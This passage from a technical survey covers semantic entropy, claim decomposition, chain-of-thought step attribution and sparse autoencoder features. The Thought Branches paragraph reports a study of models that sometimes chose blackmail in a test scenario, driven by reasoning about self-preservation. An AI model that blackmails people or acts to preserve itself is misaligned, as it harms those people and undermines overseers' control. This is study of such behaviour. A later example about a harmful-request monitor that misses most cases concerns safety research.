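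Hoche and colleagues therefore trained a model that reads the question together with each answer and produces a vector reflecting the fact being asked about. Grouping answers with this model raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.610 to 0.726 across 18 combinations of models and datasets, some with questions about images. In a related method, leaving out the question lowered the score from 0.759 to 0.742, so most of the improvement came from the training.

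That training treats all correct answers to a question as the same answer. This is reasonable when the question asks for the capital of France, but "Io" and "Europa" are different correct answers to "Name a moon of Jupiter", and a judge that had learned the rule perfectly would count them as the same.

Entailment doesn't always beat simple string matching. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of lightly cleaned-up text with entailment on two sets of short-answer questions. AUROC fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points for every method that relied on agreement between answers. In a check of 200 pairs that the entailment model had merged, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong, but the researchers did not test whether these errors caused the fall.

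How often an automated judge agrees with people depends on the kind of text. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 samples from each of two question sets by hand, and their judge matched those labels 92.7% of the time on one set and about 95% on the other. But when they raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, many answers became nonsense and the judge's accuracy fell to 61%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that several grouping methods agreed with a human rater on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs.

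### When the groups depend on the order

True mutual entailment is transitive, but a judge's verdicts about it may not be. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) found that entailment models did worse than chance on one kind of two-step inference, while people were nearly perfect. Kuhn and colleagues' program compares a new answer with only the first member of each group, so they admit that the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They say this caused no noticeable problem in practice.

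A looser rule can fail even with a perfect judge. For some of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This lets one answer be more detailed than the other, but it also means that "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, the program puts all three answers in one group, and the entropy is zero. If "1998" comes last, the program forms two groups, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

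One response is to treat each verdict as noisy evidence. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) assumes that the judge links two answers with one probability if they mean the same thing and another if they don't, then looks for groups in the resulting network. This can correct a judge's random errors, but it assumes that correct groups exist, and under the looser rule the three dates have none.

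Kernel language entropy compares answers in pairs instead of sorting them into groups. As *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it weights each pair by the number of directions in which entailment holds, then computes an entropy from the whole network. "1998" and "1 October 1998" get a weight of 1, halfway between no match and a full match. This method doesn't need a transitive relation, but it also doesn't count how many different answers the model gave.

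### How much detail matters

Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year, so the strict rule put them in separate groups and the method wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. The researchers say the difference was probably irrelevant in this context, but it would matter to a lawyer who needed to know whether the launch came before a deadline. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) describes two correct answers about mammals that fail the strict test because only one adds "like humans and dogs".

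"Paris" and "Paris, France" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France. If someone asks where a conference took place, "Paris" doesn't entail "Paris, France", because it could also mean Paris, Texas. If they only want to know the country, "Paris, France" and "Lyon, France" answer the question equally well.

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the judge to take the question into account by asking whether two texts "give the same answer to the question". This is a sensible improvement, but questions rarely specify how much detail the person wants. The same ten outputs can therefore be correctly counted as two answers for a lawyer who needs more detail and one for everybody else, just as someone who takes two flights can be counted as two passengers or one person.

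### Splitting a text into claims

Two paragraphs can agree on some points and disagree on others, so mutual entailment is too crude a test of whether they say the same thing. To apply semantic entropy to longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people about whom little is available online. They used a model to split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of them false, and agreed with how it split the text in every case. The model also wrote questions that each claim would answer, and the researchers sampled new answers to those questions. They had first considered generating each sentence again, but the model might discuss someone's family the first time and their profession the next.

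It is harder to agree on a general rule. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an atomic claim contentious. It follows Bertrand Russell's logical atomism in defining an atomic claim as one that describes one minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relation between individuals. The claim should also make sense out of context. These requirements can conflict. "She won it in 1911" needs to name the person and the prize to be clear out of context, but "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911" contains more than one fact.

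The choice matters because a common way of scoring a text, FActScore, is to report the share of its claims that a reliable source supports. Consider the sentence "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", which gets the year of the prize wrong:

| Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| She was born in Warsaw; she won the chemistry prize in 1912 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
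| She was born in Warsaw; she won the chemistry prize; she won it in 1912 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the method used to split a text into claims. It recommends relying on the score from the best method, but its measure of quality favours finer splits. One method covered the original text well and added little that wasn't there, yet came last because its claims could be divided further.

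Another approach is to accept a claim only if a source supports every part of it. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this with claims that typically split into two to four parts. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models, while requiring two to four times as many checks. In principle, splitting shouldn't change the verdict, because "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. The percentage of supported parts can change with how a claim is split, but it is more informative about a long text with one error.

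*DecMetrics* (2025) includes a test of whether a set of claims together covers the original. The test again uses an entailment model. It can detect a split that loses content, but it can't establish how far to split, because an unsplit sentence covers itself perfectly.

### Splitting reasoning into steps

Reasoning models write out a long solution, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) divided such solutions into sentences and measured how much each sentence influenced the final answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. The solutions averaged 144.2 sentences.

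For each sentence $S_i$, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, where it writes a replacement sentence $T_i$. They then compared the two sets of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \;\|\; p(A)\,\big]$$

*A* is the final answer with the original sentence, and *A′* is the final answer with a replacement. The condition after the bar keeps only replacements that differ in meaning from the original. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Suppose the model reaches the right answer 90% of the time with the original sentence and 50% of the time with a replacement, and all its wrong answers are the same. The importance is then about 0.51 nats.

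One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13 it planned to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which leads to the correct answer, 19. The success rate of the continuations rose sharply at that sentence. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, missed the sentence's effect because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across all the solutions, sentences that stated plans or doubts had more influence than sentences that carried out calculations.

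The measure depends on a rule for when two sentences mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues treat a replacement as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity in their data, so about half of the replacements count as different regardless of their meaning. If their vectors resemble the general-purpose ones that Hoche and colleagues tested, a replacement that changes only a crucial number could count as the same sentence and be excluded from the comparison.

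Another problem with removing a sentence from one place is that the model may write much the same thing later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore kept only continuations in which nothing similar appeared again. It studied four models in a test scenario where the models sometimes chose blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation were easy to eliminate, and doing so had almost no effect on that choice (0.001 to 0.003 on the same scale). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. The earlier measure had shown little difference between kinds of sentence. It measures the effect of one occurrence, while the newer one comes closer to measuring the effect of a type, using cosine similarity to decide which sentences belong to it.

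### Where to cut

*TRACES* (2026) reports that researchers have not agreed on what a step is, and that the most common choice is to cut at blank lines. *AbductionBench* (2026) follows the model's own numbering or paragraphs where it can, and otherwise counts each inference as a step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) cuts at blank lines and then joins neighbouring pieces until at most 100 remain, to save computing time, so its boundaries are set for convenience and are not based on the reasoning.

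*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) compared sentences with paragraphs in 100 solutions. Sentences were more uniform, with 89.0% serving a single function such as planning or checking, against 73.2% of paragraphs. But each solution averaged 182.3 sentences and only 111.7 paragraphs, and the overall mix of functions was similar. Smaller units can be worse for some purposes. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained models to leave out unimportant steps, and found that sentence-sized steps made the models noticeably less accurate. The paper suggests this is because the importance of fragments is harder to estimate.

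Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that makes it easier to see what depends on the cut. Let $V_t$ be the probability, just before step *t*, that the model will reach the final answer it originally gave. The advantage of the step is the change it makes:

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

If we join steps 1 and 2, the advantage of the combined step is $V_3 - V_1$, which equals $A_1 + A_2$. The total change over a passage is therefore the same however we divide it, but the number of consequential steps can change. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the probability by more than 0.1. A paragraph that raises it from 0.50 to 0.62 is consequential, but if the paragraph consists of two sentences that contribute 0.06 each, neither sentence is. Joining steps can also hide consequential ones, since a rise of 0.3 followed by a fall of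 0.3 sums to zero.

Unlike the measure in *Thought Anchors*, this one has a sign, so it distinguishes steps that lead towards the answer from steps that lead away from it. However, a logically necessary step can have zero advantage if the model was certain to write it anyway.

Du and colleagues split solutions at blank lines and estimated each probability from 50 continuations. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, only 1.8% of steps were consequential with extended thinking off. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first of these steps changed nothing, but the second identified a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

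A reader would have trouble telling those two steps apart, and so do models that act as judges. Du and colleagues asked several such models to identify the consequential steps from the text alone, and scored how well they ranked those steps above the rest. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped considerably for solutions with wrong answers, perhaps partly because the consequential step there is often the one that states the answer. For correct solutions, the trained judges still scored only 0.065 to 0.10, where noise allowed a maximum of 0.51 to 0.64. A judge can often tell from the text whether two answers agree, but researchers mostly had to run the model again to find out which steps mattered.

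## What researchers mean by a feature, and when a label is not enough

The parts inside a model are numbers, so they have no wording to compare. Researchers often give these parts short English labels, such as "references to coffee". Whether two parts with the same label are the same feature depends on what "feature" means, and researchers use the word for several different things.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses "feature" both for meaningful concepts that a network represents and for the units of an SAE. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) uses it for a vector inside the model, and reserves "concept" for a property of the input that most people would recognise. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a feature is any subspace of a representation, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and showing that the subspace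 means anything takes further evidence. Researchers also use the word for a node in a circuit, where a circuit is the part of a network that carries out some task, represented as a graph.

| Sense of "feature" | Example | Two are the same if |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One entry in an MLP's list of activations that is high for text about the Golden Gate Bridge | They have the same position in the same layer of the same model |
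| Direction | An arrow that activations move along when the text is about the bridge | They point the same way in the same space |
| Latent | Entry 31164353 in an SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet | They are the same entry in the same SAE |
| Node in a circuit | A step in working out which city the bridge is in | They have the same place in the same circuit |
| Property of the input | Being about the bridge | They are the same property |

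These criteria can give different counts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found SAEs in which separate latents have nearly identical decoder directions. Such a pair is two features if we count dictionary entries, but nearly one if we count directions.

### Vehicle and content

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word "feature" mixes up two aspects of a representation that philosophers distinguish. The vehicle is the internal part that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. In the table, the property of the input is a content, and the other four are possible vehicles.

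Map symbols also have a vehicle and a content. A red dot on a paper map and a blue pin on a phone screen are different vehicles, but both can have Madrid as their content. On another map, an identical red dot may stand for a volcano.

The question "Is this the same feature?" can therefore be about the vehicle or the content. After further training, a model might represent the Golden Gate Bridge with a new direction, or use the old direction for something else. Research on whether a model represents facts about its user is about contents, while research on whether single neurons or directions carry those facts is about vehicles.

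A representation's vehicle, the part of the model that carries it, is easier to identify than its content, which is what it represents. Williams and colleagues ask what would make a direction represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers don't agree on an answer, but there are workable tests. Under a 2026 definition by Freiesleben, a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept is present in the input, and if manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the output. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the model adds, and if removing it leaves the model unable to do sums it could do before.

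Automated labeling tests only the first condition. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short label describing them. A model then uses the label to predict whether the latent is active on other texts, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a high score shows that the label distinguishes texts that activate the latent from those that don't. It doesn't show what the latent does in the model.

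### Three latents labelled "references to coffee"

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, compared labels with behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a public set of 32 SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,000 latents and labels written by o4-mini.

Some labels worked well. A latent in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The researchers also tried steering, which means strengthening or weakening a latent's contribution while the model writes. After "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with a margarita, but with the latent strengthened it wrote coffee. In a sentence about a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast, weakening the latent changed the model's completion from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural". This latent meets both of Freiesleben's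 conditions reasonably well.

Across the 32 layers, more than 150 latents had labels that mentioned coffee. Three, in layers 6, 19 and 29, shared the label "references to coffee", but they were active on different parts of the same coffee-related text and had different effects when used for steering. The latent in layer 29 was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

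Ronge and colleagues conclude that this latent refers to the token "coff" and not to coffee. Its label is probably accurate on most text, since people write about coffee much more often than about coffins, but it misdescribes what the latent refers to.

The differences in steering are weaker evidence that the contents differ. The researchers also found that steering tends to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little effect in late ones. Two latents with the same content could therefore steer the model differently because they are in different layers.

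A comparison within one layer avoids this problem. Layer 18 has five latents with different coffee-related labels, and the researchers chose a list of ten words or phrases to fit each label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching latent more than the other four. The latent labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself, but it was active after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison. So a difference in labels can also be a poor guide to how two latents differ.

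These examples show that two features can have the same label but different content. Because the examples were selected, we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail.

### Plausible labels from random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good label shows that an SAE has learned something about the model. They prevented SAEs from learning some of what they normally learn. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's directions random, which largely fixes the texts that activate each latent. In the mildest version, training could change each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting value stayed at 0.8 or above.

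The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. To score each label, GPT-4o-mini used it to distinguish 50 texts that activated the latent from 50 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Labels for one type of fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, and labels for the mildest version scored 0.88. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents had labels that scored above 0.7.

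Another test involved copying latent values from one city name to another to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74. The mildest version reached 0.78, but the version with fixed random decoder directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The fixed versions were also worse at reconstructing activations. One type of SAE reproduced 85% of the variation when fully trained, 79% in the mildest version, and about 60% with either the encoder or the decoder fixed.

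Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but most of the close matches come from the mildest version, which is not very random. If *r* is the starting direction, training can produce any direction of the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where *u* is any direction at a right angle to *r*. Two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. On the other hand, the 0.7 threshold that Leask and colleagues used to match latents in GPT-2 would count every one of these trained directions as the same as its random starting point. A threshold that lenient can't show that two SAEs have learned the same thing.

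Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9%. So SAEs can find the true directions, but reproducing the activations accurately doesn't prove that they have found them.

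Labels can also score well when the network has learned nothing. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who applied SAEs to language models with random weights. Such a network's activations still depend on its input, so a latent could pick out texts that contain a certain word. A label for that latent would describe a real pattern in the text, but not anything the network had learned.

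### Five criteria for one meaning

Researchers usually hope that an SAE's latents will be monosemantic, meaning that each has a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, finds five criteria for this in current research:

- The unit is active on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
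- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- It can't be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. The latent in layer 29 has a short and apparently accurate description, "active on words that start with 'coff'", but coffee and coffins don't form a coherent topic.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the criteria by purpose. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single variable that makes a causal difference in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. A coherent set of activating texts is therefore only evidence that a unit is monosemantic.

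The two constitutive criteria are sensible but incomplete. To decide whether a unit corresponds to a single variable, we need to know what makes something one variable and not two. This could start the kind of regress that Carrara and De Florio describe, unless the chosen level of detail determines what counts as one variable. If it does, whether a unit is monosemantic depends on what we are explaining. A latent for dogs might count as monosemantic when we explain how a model distinguishes animals from vehicles, but not when we explain how it distinguishes greyhounds from poodles.

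Scoring a whole SAE by averaging over its latents is also a problem, because some latents matter much more than others. Zhang and Wang measured each latent's share of the total activation on an input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. In some SAEs that appeared monosemantic on standard measures, the latents with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest. An explanation that relies on those latents can be poor even if the average latent is easy to interpret.

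### Active only for a concept, or whenever it is present

According to *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), the activation of a monosemantic unit "reliably corresponds to a specific semantic pattern". This could mean that the pattern is present whenever the unit is active, or that the unit is active whenever the pattern is present. These are different probabilities:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

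$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

(*Scaling Monosemanticity* uses "specificity" in this sense. Statisticians would call it precision.)

Suppose a company monitors a chatbot with a latent labelled "harmful requests". The latent is active on 200 of 1,000 harmful requests and on only two harmless ones. Its specificity, meaning the share of activating requests that are harmful, is about 99%, so anyone who reads the texts that activate it will think it is an excellent detector. But its sensitivity, the share of harmful requests that activate it, is 20%, so the company will miss the other 800.

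Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without labels, because a failure could otherwise be due to an inaccurate label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent and asked for ten similar ones. The latent's score is the share of the new texts that activate it.

They sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They kept the 2,061 that were active often enough to test and still active on most shortened excerpts. Of these, 1,347 had labels that scored at least 0.9, normally a very good result. But 82 of those had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. These 23 have clear descriptions by the usual standard, but don't reliably activate on text that fits those descriptions.

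The new texts might not have been similar enough, so the researchers showed people a latent's activating texts along with one more text, without saying where it came from. People rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the others, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, although 82 is only about 6% of the well-labelled ones. Some low scores may be due to chance, because each latent was tested on ten texts, and a latent that is really active on half of such texts would score 0.2 or less about one time in 18. But the true proportion could also be higher than 6%, because the selection excluded most latents and may have favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs. One known cause of poor sensitivity is that a latent for mathematics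 may stay inactive when a more specific latent for algebra is active.

A latent with low sensitivity may respond unreliably to the concept that people see in its texts, or it may respond reliably to something narrower that people don't notice. The human ratings show only that people see no difference between the texts. The model may still respond to one, so the ratings aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

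### The strong feature hypothesis

Some plans for making AI safe involve listing all of a model's features and checking whether each is dangerous. This would work only if a long enough list could describe the whole model. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay giving a Google DeepMind researcher's personal view, examines what that would require.

The essay accepts that networks represent many features as single directions. The strong feature hypothesis is that they represent all or nearly all features this way, and that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Evidence for the weaker claim does little to support the stronger one. Researchers have found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and many other things, but they were looking for directions, so their findings don't show how much of the model works differently.

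One of the essay's examples is a variable that counts how many times a program has repeated a step. A direction representing this counter would play a single causal role, but it wouldn't correspond to any property of the input. A label based on the texts that activate it would probably be meaningless, and we would have to understand the direction through the procedure it belongs to. According to the essay, nobody knows whether language models keep such counters while processing a single model token.

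A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the counter does have a meaning, namely the number of repetitions so far. Each direction could then have one meaning, but the usual method of finding it, looking at the texts that activate the direction, would still fail.

The essay's other main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without explicitly representing it. A chess program must move its knights correctly, but it may not contain anything that represents the rule. Many small mechanisms could together produce the right moves, and the rule would then be missing from any list of directions, however long. This argument is about what is possible, and it doesn't show how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit in this way. But anyone who plans to check every feature for danger needs some reason to think that dangerous knowledge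 isn't tacit.

Neither objection makes SAEs useless. The essay's author works on them, and says that they need only the modest claim and superposition.

### Six claims about a feature

Two researchers who disagree about whether a model "has a coffee feature" may be making different claims. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which need different evidence:

| Level | What a researcher would have to show for coffee |
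|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations help to predict whether the text is about coffee |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder, such as a linear one, can read this from the activations to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | An analysis of the activations recovers the coffee direction itself, apart from its sign, length and place in the list |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction that includes the coffee feature replaces its activations |
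| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | An explanation in terms of the feature correctly predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to |

When people say that a model "encodes" something, they are making a claim at the first level. A label with a high score is evidence for such a claim, because a high score means that the latent's activation carries information about whether the text fits the label.

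A higher level doesn't always imply the ones below it, and evidence for one level may not establish the next. For example, an analysis can find the right direction even though the model never uses it, and a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing how the model computed it.

The mention of a pathway at level 5 matters for the latent that responds to "coff". Its effect seems to depend on a piece of spelling, even though suppressing it would probably make the model write "coffee" less often, which looks like evidence of a coffee feature. The experiment with the funeral sentence revealed the dependence on spelling only because the researchers tried a word unrelated to the drink.

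When we say that two models share a feature, we also have to specify whether we mean the content or its vehicle, such as the direction that encodes it. Two models may both encode whether a text is about coffee even if no direction in one matches a direction in the other. They would then represent the same content with different vehicles.

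## Whether features have smallest parts and a complete list

Anyone who wants to list all of a model's features needs to know when the list is finished, and whether each entry is one feature or several. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good rival, a complete one leaves out nothing that an explanation of the model needs, and the units of an atomic one don't divide into smaller units. (Uniqueness also requires that the same features return when researchers repeat the analysis.)

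There was some reason to hope that SAEs would find such a set. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small one-layer language model and conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". A smaller dictionary would then summarize that set, with one latent covering a cluster of similar features.

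### One latent becomes several

Feature splitting happens when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found an example in base64, a code that represents computer data as strings of letters and digits. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, and their SAE with 4,096 had three. One of the three activated more on letters and another more on digits. The researchers understood the third only after they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

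They think the split between letters and digits comes from the tokenizer. Two digits in a row would usually form a single model token, so after a token with one digit, the model can predict that something other than a digit comes next. The smaller dictionary did not capture this distinction, which affects the model's predictions.

Splitting alone is not evidence against canonical units. If each latent in the smaller dictionary split into its own group of latents in the larger one, the smaller dictionary would summarize the larger one. But Bricken and colleagues already noticed that features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows, so a larger dictionary isn't just a finer division of a smaller one.

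### A general latent goes silent

The word "short" starts with S, so if an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for "short", both should be active on "short". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found that often only the more specific latent is active. They call this "feature absorption".

Their main example comes from layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with about 16,000 latents. Latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the correct first letter far more than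 switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity term in the SAE's loss explains this behaviour. Suppose that two features have directions *a* and *b*, each of length 1 and at a right angle to the other, and that both are present with a strength of 1. An SAE with one latent for each needs two activations of 1. A common sparsity penalty is the sum of the activations, which is 2 here. A single latent that points halfway between *a* and *b* needs only one activation:

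$$a + b = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The copy is just as accurate, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. In a test with four artificial features, Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a combined latent, even though it had enough latents for all four.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because they included only cases in which the general latent was completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes many cases in which the general latent stays weakly active.

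Absorption makes it hard to say what a latent represents. Latent 6510 responds to words that start with S, except "short" and any other words the SAE happened to learn as exceptions. Another SAE may have a latent with the same decoder direction but different exceptions.

### Colours and shapes

The sparsity penalty can also combine features that have nothing to do with each other. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents objects by colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). Two dictionaries can describe every object exactly:

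| Dictionary | Number of latents | Active for a blue square |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for each colour and each shape | 3 + 3 = 6 | "blue" and "square" |
| One latent for each combination | 3 × 3 = 9 | "blue square" |

The same calculation gives a penalty of 2 with six latents and about 1.41 with nine, so training favours the nine if the dictionary has room for them. A larger dictionary has room for more combinations, so enlarging it can move its latents further from the smallest parts.

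The six latents seem more basic because adding a star to the shapes would require one more latent in the first dictionary and three more in the second. But this is an argument for having fewer latents in total, whereas the penalty favors having fewer active at once.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching. They moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, the difference between the activations and the SAE's copy of them. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

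Adding a latent to the smaller dictionary should reduce the error if it carries information the dictionary lacks, and increase the error if the dictionary already has that information, because it is then included twice. In GPT-2, latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly reduced the error when added, and the others mostly increased it. This supports the 0.7 cut-off for new latents, at least as a rule of thumb for these SAEs.

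When the SAE with 1,536 latents was compared with the SAE with 768, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below the similarity cut-off. Adding these latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half the difference in error between the two SAEs. One of the added latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

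The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just less detailed. Stitching can't show that every dictionary is incomplete, because it always needs a larger one for comparison. But the error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no sign that the list was complete. Some of that fall may come from new combinations of old information.

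The cut-off can also misclassify combinations. A latent for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to both "blue" and "square", so it narrowly counts as a match for each. A latent that combines "large", "blue" and "square" equally has a similarity of only 0.58 to each, so it would count as new even if the smaller dictionary already had all three parts. Measuring the error should reveal such a case, but Leask and colleagues sorted latents by similarity because testing every combination would have taken too much compute.

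Replacing latents in the smaller dictionary with their matches from the larger one usually meant that fewer latents were active at once. Some of the inserted latents resembled several of the removed ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", which suggested that these inserted latents were combinations.

### Taking latents apart

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction by combining a few shared parts, called meta-latents. The meta-SAE for the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction.

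The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To check whether the decompositions generally made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a fairly easy test, because the four wrong options were random latents that could often be ruled out by general topic alone.

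The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variation in the decoder directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain less than a tenth, so the latents do share parts. But almost half of the variation remains unexplained, and it may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German physicists.

The experiment shows that many decoder directions are not atomic, but not that the model builds its representation of Einstein from the parts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features may have similar directions because they lead to similar predictions. An intervention could help decide between these explanations. If the model does build the representation from parts, removing only the "German" part of the Einstein latent should make it worse at questions about his nationality but not about his physics.

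We also don't know whether the meta-latents are atomic, since someone could train a third SAE on them. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task. They note that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Atoms that stay distinguishable

Several papers from late 2026 try to define basic units more exactly. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* begins with the problem that different sets of directions can add up to the same activation vector. The nine-latent dictionary has this problem if the network can represent two objects at once:

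$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}$$

Both sides are the sum of blue, red, square and circle, so the vector doesn't reveal which two latents produced it.

The paper defines atoms as directions that can rebuild every activation vector, with at most *K* in use at a time, and that overlap very little. It proves that each vector has only one such decomposition if

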